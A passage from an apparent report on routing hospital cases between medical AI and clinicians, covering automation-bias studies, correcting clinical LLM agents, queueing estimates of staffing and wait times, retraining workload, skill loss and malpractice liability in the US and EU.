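If the routing rule misses the known errors and staff can recognise the subgroup in advance, the hospital can add a fixed exclusion that sends every case in the subgroup to clinicians. In the worked example, this would send 100 cases to clinicians and cover all 60 systematic errors, while deferring 200 cases by confidence covered six of them.

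## Presenting deferred cases so that clinicians decide well

Researchers who estimate the benefit of deferral, including the CoDoC team, usually assume that clinicians decide deferred cases just as they would without AI.

A clinician who receives a deferred case, though, may know that the AI has held back an answer, and the deferred cases are a different mix from the usual worklist. Either difference could change how well the clinician decides.

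### When clinicians know that the AI has withheld its answer

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians had to treat patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which is sudden, serious difficulty breathing. Its three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of these or none, so every patient required three separate decisions.

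The team turned the records of 45 real patients into vignettes, which are short case descriptions, here with the history, examination, blood results and chest X-ray. An AI model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. Of these 135 predictions, the team picked out 28 that were nearly all wrong. The experiment had three steps:

1. Each clinician treated three patients without AI.
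2. The team introduced the AI and randomly assigned each clinician to one of two groups.
3. Each clinician treated six more patients, three of whom had at least one of the 28 bad predictions. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced the bad ones with the message "the model defers to you".

Clinicians in the second group had to choose the correct meaning of this message before continuing, which was that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should judge for themselves. The table covers only the decisions to which the 28 bad predictions applied.

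| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments they had caused, but not the missed ones. Out of 100 needed treatments, clinicians missed 31 when they worked without AI and 42 when the AI deferred to them. This increase was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

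They suggest two reasons. Some clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had passed the check. Others may have concentrated on the conditions for which they could see a score. Both explanations apply to software that withholds only some of its answers about a patient. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Deferral may therefore cause fewer problems in a tool that looks only for effusions than in one that reports on 14 findings and leaves one blank.

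Deferral can still be the better choice even if it increases misses this much. The expected-loss calculation for the chest-tube model used an assumed miss rate of 10% for radiologists on untreated effusions. If deferral raised that rate by the same proportion as in the experiment, they would miss about 13.5%, and the loss per deferred film would rise from 0.42 to 0.45. The loss if the AI decides is 0.72, so the hospital should still defer. Where clinicians are only slightly better than the AI, the extra misses could cancel the benefit of deferring.

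The effect seemed to depend on experience. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when predictions were withheld than when clinicians worked without AI. The difference was 2 points among the 78 who had used one. Clinicians may learn with practice what a withheld prediction means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

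The experiment has other limits. Clinicians completed it online in about 20 minutes, with no real patient at risk, and might be more careful on a ward. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later misses. On the other hand, the team used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so about nine in ten of those withheld were wrong. A real routing rule would show clinicians more wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones.

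### When the deferred cases are mostly alike

Routing rules tend to pick out kinds of case that were rare in training. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, used chest X-rays to test a confidence threshold and two forms of learning to defer. Only 3.2% of the training films showed pneumothorax, the rarer class. When each rule was set to defer 10% of all films, the rules deferred between 38% and 48% of the films showing pneumothorax.

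This may be what the hospital wants, since a model that has seen few examples of a disease probably needs help with it. Pesenti and colleagues were concerned about how it affects the person who receives the cases. They recruited members of the public online and analysed the answers of 226 of them. Each participant sorted 150 galaxy images, which a routing rule had deferred, into smooth and non-smooth. Half of the images were smooth for one group, 90% for a second and 10% for a third. Participants received no feedback on their answers during the task.

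Participants did worse on whichever kind of galaxy made up most of their set. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when nearly all the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when few were. Average accuracy over all images was 75% in the balanced group and 65% to 66% in the other two. However, the mix had no significant overall effect in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and images.

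The likely explanation is that people expect the right answers to vary, so after a long run of the same answer they start to doubt themselves and switch. Psychologists know this effect from multiple-choice exams. In the two lopsided groups, these switches were wrong more often after longer runs.

The figures don't apply directly to clinicians. Radiologists know that most films don't show a pneumothorax, whereas the participants had seen six examples of each kind of galaxy and had no reason to expect a nine-to-one split. The deferred X-rays were also less lopsided than the full set. If 32 of 1,000 films show a pneumothorax, the rules would defer 100 films, including 12 to 15 of those 32, so about 86% of the deferred films would show none, compared with 97% of all films.

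Trained observers may even make the opposite mistake. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies of airport security and breast screening in which people overlooked targets because the targets were rare. The hand-written rule for the chest-tube model could lead radiologists to miss effusions in the same way, because it sends them 800 films without a tube, 95% of which show no effusion. A hospital should therefore tell clinicians roughly how many deferred cases turn out to show disease, and track misses and false alarms separately.

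### Leaving the errors for clinicians to catch

Experiments suggest that, even when AI only advises, it is unsafe for a hospital to skip deferral, show clinicians all the advice and trust them to reject the errors, particularly when those errors are systematic.

An earlier trial by Jabbour's team, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), also used vignettes of respiratory failure. The team randomly assigned 457 clinicians to see AI predictions with or without explanations. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Accuracy without AI was 73%, according to The Hospitalist. It rose by 4.4 points with standard predictions and explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with biased predictions. The explanations, which marked areas of the image, didn't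 prevent the drop in accuracy.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
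|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice because the AI was simulated. Still, the ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a clinician's experience with a model that has a systematic error. A radiologist who has seen the chest-tube model read treated effusions correctly for months has good reason to trust it, and may also trust it on untreated ones.

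Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested false alarms on scans of the brain's blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the false alarms. The study had only nine readers, so the difference between experience levels is uncertain.

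Clinicians also follow bad advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three vignettes. These physicians averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. The drop on the three vignettes with errors was probably larger, since the averages include the three without. But no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none.

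Harmful advice gets through in real clinics too. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a language model in African primary care in which 67 of 115 harmful recommendations reached the final clinical record.

Clinicians can also err in the other direction by rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithmic aversion. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies describe both problems and note that recent studies cast doubt on whether humans and AI will catch each other's errors.

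### Correcting an AI agent

Some language-model agents recommend tests, treatments and discharge as a patient's case develops. A clinician who spots an error can take over the case, or correct the agent and let it continue. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested what happens after a correction by replaying 300 past hospital admissions and teaching cases in stages.

The researchers stopped each system after its first serious error, then continued different versions from that point. One version got no feedback, another was told only to reconsider because its decision had been rejected, and a third received a detailed correction that explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. A language model drafted these corrections using only what was known at that stage. Clinicians then rated the results for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

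| Feedback | Original error fixed at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Detailed correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A rejection without a reason was hardly better than no feedback. Detailed corrections fixed most errors, but nearly a third of them were followed by new problems. Only 39.6% of the corrected cases had the error fixed, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem within two stages. One possible reason is that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a detailed correction and 13% after a simple rejection.

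Corrections written by the treating clinician might work better, since the raters considered only 72% of the drafted corrections fully valid. At least two-thirds of the errors also came from fairly small open-weight models, and stronger agents may handle corrections differently. Until someone has tested this, a clinician who corrects an agent should give the reason and check its next few decisions, especially when new results arrive. If nobody has time for that, having the clinician take over the case completely is safer.

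### Hiding the output or showing it with a warning

Hiding the AI's output is the obvious choice when that output is usually wrong, as with the chest-tube model's answers on untreated effusions. To reduce the misses that Jabbour and colleagues found, the software could prompt clinicians for a separate decision on each condition for which it hides the output, so that they are less likely to mistake a missing output for a negative result. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

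For a tool that looks for a single finding, the hospital could also put deferred films into the ordinary reading list unmarked. This comes closest to a workflow without AI. It works less well if radiologists see the AI's answer on all the other films, because they will notice when it is missing. The software should still record the deferral so that the hospital can later check how those cases turned out.

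Showing the output with a warning makes more sense when the output still contains useful information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the vignettes contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for the advice on each case. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

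The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light caused the difference. The light's ratings came from three other language models, so it would probably stay green for an error that all of them share. For a known systematic error, the hospital should instead show the warning whenever a case has the feature that defines the subgroup, such as the absence of a tube.

### Asking for the clinician's view first

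Clinicians can also record their own decision before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this order with 46 physicians who answered questions about skin diseases. After each answer, the physicians saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

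Physicians who answered before seeing the model's answer were still sometimes misled by it. When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Everyone in the study answered first, so it can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the model's answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. Physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either order.

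The largest example comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that checks each part of the record after the clinician fills it in. Clinicians must look at a red alert before continuing, but reviewing a yellow one is optional, and green means no concern. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study didn't compare checking the clinician's entries with showing the AI's advice first, and some of its authors work for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

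At Penda, the developers first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. For a deferred case, the software should therefore show any AI output after the clinician records a decision but before they tell the patient.

Recording the first answer also gives the hospital the independent clinician readings required for learning to defer, but it takes time and so adds to the workload. Simply asking people to stop and think again may achieve little. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial with medical students in which such a technique, called cognitive forcing, did not reduce diagnostic errors.

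### Explaining the deferral and training staff

The software can also display the reason it deferred a case. Most research on AI explanations concerns the reasons for an answer, and the results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Marking the image areas behind the predictions raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain could be due to chance.

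Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. When physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

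A reason for deferral describes the AI's weakness and doesn't argue for a diagnosis. The message "No chest tube is visible, and this tool is unreliable on such films" explains why the case was deferred without suggesting whether there is fluid. "Low confidence" is much less informative. A message that the tool tends to miss effusions might make radiologists look harder, but could also lead them to report fluid that isn't there. The studies described here did not compare such messages, so a hospital would have to test them.

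General training in AI is not enough to protect clinicians from flawed AI advice. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they still did worse when the advice was flawed. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, though doing so was optional.

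Practice with the specific tool may help more. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests clinicians learned to avoid the errors. The galaxy participants, who got no feedback, did not improve over 150 images. A hospital should therefore show staff examples of cases the tool gets wrong and tell them how their own deferred cases turned out.

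### Trying out the design

For the chest-tube model, a sensible starting point is to hide the AI's answer on films without a tube, give the neutral reason above and require a yes or no on effusion. The hospital can then test whether radiologists read these films as well as they would without AI. It gives each radiologist the same films twice, once as ordinary films and once as deferred ones, far enough apart that they forget the details. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, left six weeks between the readings without AI and those with it. Half the radiologists should see the deferred version first, so that practice doesn't favour either version.

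The films should contain effusions at about the rate expected among deferred cases, and the radiologists shouldn't know which films belong to the test. In a test with 50 untreated effusions, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 14% means two more missed films, which could easily be due to chance. The hospital should therefore keep counting misses after it starts using the design.

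## Estimating the workload and staffing for it

Every deferred case takes up a clinician's time, so before a hospital turns on a routing rule, it has to estimate how many hours the rule will require and how long patients will wait. The hours are simple to calculate:

hours per day = cases per day × share deferred × minutes per deferred case / 60.

If a hospital takes 240 scans in an eight-hour day and defers 30% of them to clinicians, the clinicians have 72 scans to read. At 5 minutes each, this takes six hours, so one clinician could do it in an eight-hour shift with two hours to spare. But cases will still wait, because they arrive unevenly and the spare time often comes when there is nothing to read.

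### From hours to waiting times

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of the wait. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, apply it to radiology. In their simplest model, cases arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and one clinician reads them in order of arrival without breaks. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are quick and a few take very long. If *λ* cases arrive per hour and the clinician can read *μ* per hour, the average wait before reading begins is

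*λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)) hours.

If a clinician can read 12 cases an hour and receives 9, the average wait is 9/(12 × 3) = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. If the clinician receives 11 an hour, the wait rises to 11/(12 × 1) = 0.92 hours, or 55 minutes.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the clinician is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
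| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 115 minutes |

If the AI defers 12 or more cases an hour, the backlog keeps growing. The hospital in the example receives 30 scans an hour, so a rise in the share deferred from 30% to 37% would take it from 9 deferred cases an hour to 11. A slightly stricter confidence threshold, or a new scanner that lowers the AI's confidence scores, could easily cause such a rise.

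These are long-run averages, so a clinician who starts each shift with an empty list would not build up a 55-minute wait on the first morning. Waits are longer than the formula predicts when cases with the same systematic error arrive together, as may happen when one clinic sends all its films at the end of a session.

Adding a second clinician at 11 cases an hour would cut the average wait from 55 minutes to just over one minute. Each would be busy less than half the time, so the hospital would need to give them other work they can interrupt. Sharing a list also shortens waits. When two clinicians each have their own list of 9 cases an hour, patients wait 15 minutes on average, but if the clinicians share one list of 18 an hour, the wait falls to about 6 minutes.

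Reading urgent cases first shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for other cases, leaving the average unchanged. If three of the nine cases an hour are urgent, and the clinician finishes the current case before taking the next urgent one, urgent cases wait 5 minutes and the others 20, so the average is still 15. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) finds the same kind of trade-off in simulations of a department with several AI triage tools, with some patients waiting less and others longer.

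The approach has matched real data reasonably well. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) used a model that included several radiologists to predict the effect of a triage tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at one academic hospital. During working hours, the model predicted that reports on patients with a clot would be ready 29.6 minutes sooner, and the hospital's records showed 22.2 minutes. On nights and weekends, the model predicted 2.1 minutes and the records showed 2.8. The test was not very strict, because the 22.2-minute figure had a margin of error of about 16 minutes either way.

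The difference between day and night came from how busy the radiologists were. The team's figures imply that three radiologists were occupied about 94% of the time during working hours and 64% at other times. The model predicted that adding a fourth radiologist during the day would have removed nearly all of the tool's benefit. To make its own estimate, a hospital can measure reading times as this team did, using the time between a clinician closing one case and closing the next, and excluding gaps of more than an hour.

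### Why deferred cases take longer

A hospital that multiplies the number of deferred cases by its average reading time will underestimate the workload, because routing rules tend to pick out abnormal or unclear cases, which take longer to read. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 chest X-rays. When they couldn't see the AI's output, they averaged 13.1 seconds on X-rays in which the AI had found nothing and 18.4 seconds on the others. Seeing the output reduced the first average to 10.8 seconds but made no difference to the second.

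Suppose radiologists read only the 188 films the chest-tube model flags and leave the 812 it clears to the model. Based on those reading times without AI, they would read 81% fewer films but save only 75% of their reading time.

The gap is wider in breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German study behind Vara's certification. The AI marked 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the rest, so leaving the mammograms marked normal to the AI would save about 46% of reading time. This figure may be somewhat low because the radiologists could see the "normal" label, which may have led them to read those mammograms faster.

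A small increase in reading time can make the wait much longer. If deferred scans take 6 minutes to read instead of the average 5, the clinician can read only 10 an hour. With 9 arriving each hour, patients wait 54 minutes instead of the 15 the hospital planned for.

### AI that decides only when it is confident

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested how much a confidence rule could reduce radiologists' reading workload in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes the study, which used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. For each examination, the AI estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that probability was. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to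 recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

The team chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested the rule on the other half.

| | Two radiologists | AI when confident, otherwise two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

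The uncertainty estimate identified cases on which the AI performed worse, with an AUROC of 0.87 on uncertain cases and 0.96 on certain ones. Under the rule, the AI would have confidently cleared one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found.

The study was retrospective, so it relied on the same assumption about deferred readings as the tests of CoDoC. It also counted examinations, not hours, and Verboom said that further research should measure the effect on reading time. If the mammograms that the AI decided took 39 seconds each and the others 67, as in Germany, the rule would save about 26% of reading time instead of 38%. The saving could be higher, because the AI's confident decisions included some recalls, and radiologists probably take longer over suspicious mammograms than clearly normal ones.

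Women might also object to some of the saving, because the AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions and Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Having radiologists check every recall the AI proposed would add little work, because the programme recalls only about 24 women in 1,000. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain score, so a clinic that sees many of them should expect to defer more cases.

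### The Swedish trial: routing by risk

The strongest evidence on workload comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, each mammogram received a risk score, and one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores while two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, which on its own implies 45% fewer readings.

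*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an actual reduction in workload of 44.2%, and 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI compared with 5.0 without. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the trial's full results, including cancers that appeared after a clear screening result. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

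The trial shows that a screening programme can greatly reduce reading without finding fewer cancers. It is weaker evidence for deferral, because the score estimated how likely a woman was to have cancer, not how likely the AI was to be wrong. If the AI systematically fails to recognise a kind of tumour, women who have it get low scores, so only one radiologist reads their mammograms, and that radiologist also sees the low score. Tumours that the AI recognises easily get two readers. Routing by likely error would instead assign the second reader to the mammograms the AI is most likely to misread.

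But at least one radiologist still read every woman's mammograms in the trial, which gave some protection against the AI's misses. The trial can't show how much of the gain in sensitivity came from the scores and how much from the marks. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) lists further limits: the trial took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

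### Reading is only part of the job

A 44% cut in reading frees less than 44% of a radiologist's week because radiologists also do other work. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated how much time Norway's breast screening programme would save if AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each examination. At one minute per reading, the programme's 247,122 examinations in 2024 took 6.5 person-years of radiologists' time. Halving this would save 3.3 person-years, or about 4.5% of all the work radiologists do at the country's breast centres.

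Follow-up work could easily use up that saving. Assessing each recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessments would take 10.8 person-years instead of 6.2, an increase larger than the time saved on reading.

Resolving disagreements between readers also takes time. In a simulation on 275,900 mammograms, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that using AI as the second reader would reduce the human workload by 30% to 45%, but raise the share of cases that need arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%. Hovda and colleagues allow 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for each case that needs a consensus decision. At that rate, the extra arbitration would add 1.1 minutes per examination, slightly more than the minute saved by replacing a reader. Their allowance is deliberately generous,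 and a programme in which a single radiologist settles disagreements would spend less time on them. Even so, a hospital should include arbitration and follow-up in its estimate, and measure both during a trial period.

### Rules that allow for backlog and fatigue

Most routing rules treat clinicians as equally available at all hours. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes the threshold for review depend on the backlog. It adds the delay that one more case would cause for everyone behind it to the other drawbacks of review, so the AI keeps more cases as the queue lengthens.

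The rule estimates the AI's reliability from completed reviews. It gets no feedback on answers it accepts, so it starts with a low estimate and defers more cases until it has evidence. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue helped when experts couldn't keep up and made no difference otherwise.

Under such a rule in a hospital, the same patient might see a clinician in a quiet hour but not in a busy one. This may be tolerable for merely doubtful cases, but for a known systematic error it would bring back the harm that deferral was meant to prevent. The hospital should therefore exempt cases affected by a known error from the backlog rule, and either find more staff or let the cases wait.

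Clinicians' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a routing rule that tracks how many cases a clinician has read, described in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They assumed that accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls towards a minimum. The rule keeps the share of deferred cases within limits that the developer sets, and in their tests it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage.

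Mou and colleagues propose a rule based on the clinician's recent results instead of an assumed pattern. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day, the rule raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to about 0.837. The team took the pattern of tiredness from a study of trainee radiologists but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the real gain would probably be smaller. A system that rarely defers will also be slow to detect that a clinician has recovered.

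All three studies simulated the experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* assumes that the experts are always right, while Zhang and colleagues assume that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers before the next day. Mou and colleagues also replayed real people's answers about everyday photographs, and most of the benefit remained, but no clinicians took part.

Fatigue would also have to be severe to change the decision for the chest-tube model. A tired radiologist who detected 80% of untreated effusions instead of 90% would still do far better than the AI, which detects 30%. Adjusting for fatigue matters more when the clinician and the AI are about equally good. Breaks and shorter reading sessions are simpler remedies, and they don't require the hospital to keep a running record of each clinician's errors. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor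 staff.

### The labour of retraining

Deferral takes time every day, whereas most of the work of retraining comes at the start. Suppose a developer needs 2,000 newly labelled films to correct the chest-tube model and another 1,250 to test it, enough to include about 50 untreated effusions. If two radiologists label every film and each takes two minutes per film, labelling takes about 133 hours for the training films and 83 for the test films, a total of about 217 hours, not counting engineers' time.

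Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest films a day and uses the hand-written rule that sends every film without a tube to a radiologist. If the rule sends 80 films a day, reading them takes two hours at a minute and a half each. If the retrained model allowed the hospital to defer only 20 films a day, it would save an hour and a half daily, and the time saved would equal the 217 hours after about 144 days.

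Each hospital's workload depends on who labels the films. A vendor with 50 customers can label them once, which works out to less than five hours per hospital, whereas each hospital that relies on deferral has to staff it separately. A hospital that retrains its own model has to do all 217 hours of labelling itself, usually with the same radiologists who read the deferred cases. Over three months, that is more than three hours every working day, which could make a 15-minute queue much longer.

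Each hospital still has work to do even if the vendor retrains the model. Hovda and colleagues note that local validation, pilot testing and continuing quality checks take up the time of radiologists, medical physicists and IT staff, many of whom are already in short supply. Hospitals must repeat part of the testing for each later update. Monitoring is necessary with either approach, and takes 40 hours a year if a radiologist checks 100 films a month at two minutes each.

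### Loss of skill

A staffing plan should also consider whether clinicians will stay good at work that the AI now does. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on this. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The share of these colonoscopies in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

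The fall is too large to attribute easily to chance, but the study was not randomised, and a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. The doctors had also used AI as an assistant rather than handing cases over to it. Deferral might affect skill differently, because clinicians would still make decisions unaided. However, they would see fewer cases and a different mix, which may itself affect accuracy. Under the Dutch rule, a radiologist who now reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 3,100, with far fewer of the clearest ones. Trainees could lose more than experienced staff, since they learn what normal looks like from routine cases.

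The random sample of AI-decided cases that clinicians read as a safety check can also give them practice. In the example at the start of this section, the AI decides 168 scans a day, and reading 5% of them would add about eight scans and 40 minutes of work. Clinicians can read these scans when the queue is empty, because no patient is waiting for the result of a check. Putting them in the ordinary queue would raise arrivals from 9 to about 10 an hour and the average wait from 15 minutes to 25.

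## Settling who is accountable

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Her chest X-ray shows an effusion and no tube, but nobody reports the effusion, and a week later she is in intensive care. Who is accountable for the missed diagnosis depends on how it happened. The developer may have left a known fault in the model, or retraining may have introduced a new one. The hospital may have sent the X-ray to a radiologist who misread it, or the routing rule may have left it with the AI.

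A court can award the patient compensation, a medical board can discipline the doctor, and a regulator can act against the manufacturer. DiMe, a US society for digital medicine, points out that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so clearing a device for sale doesn't settle whether a doctor used it properly. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so any answer about who is accountable is partly a prediction from older law.

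### The rules on compensation

To win a malpractice case in the US or Germany, a patient must generally show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the US a jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side, whereas German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. In both countries, a hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be at fault itself, for instance if its procedures were unsafe.

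Suing the developer is harder in the US. Courts disagree on whether software counts as a product. The FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims, but most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that usually doesn't. Contracts can also protect developers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

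In the EU, claims against doctors and hospitals fall under national law. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review from Romania, explains that a radiologist is liable only if they were at fault and the fault caused the harm, while defects in equipment come under separate rules. The EU has rewritten those rules in a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. That is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. Under the new one:

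- Software, including AI, is a product, and its manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless.
- The manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, if the matter was within its control.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also do so if a defect is likely but too technical for the patient to prove without excessive difficulty.
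- No contract can exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not protect it.

The presumptions could make a significant difference, because *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the law and ethics, finds that the opacity of AI makes it hard to establish what caused an error. However, they help only in claims against manufacturers. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

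### Four ways to miss the same effusion

The table gives the likely outcome for the woman with the effusion. Courts can divide the blame in any of these situations.

| What went wrong | Who controlled the risk | Who is likely to answer in the US | Who is likely to answer in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knew of the error pattern and did not retrain | The developer, and the hospital once it knew | The developer, unless its licence or FDA approval protects it; the hospital if it ignored a warning | The developer, without proof of fault under the new directive |
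| The retrained model made a new error | Whoever retrained and tested the model | The developer or hospital, if its testing was careless | Whoever retrained the model, if the new version is defective |
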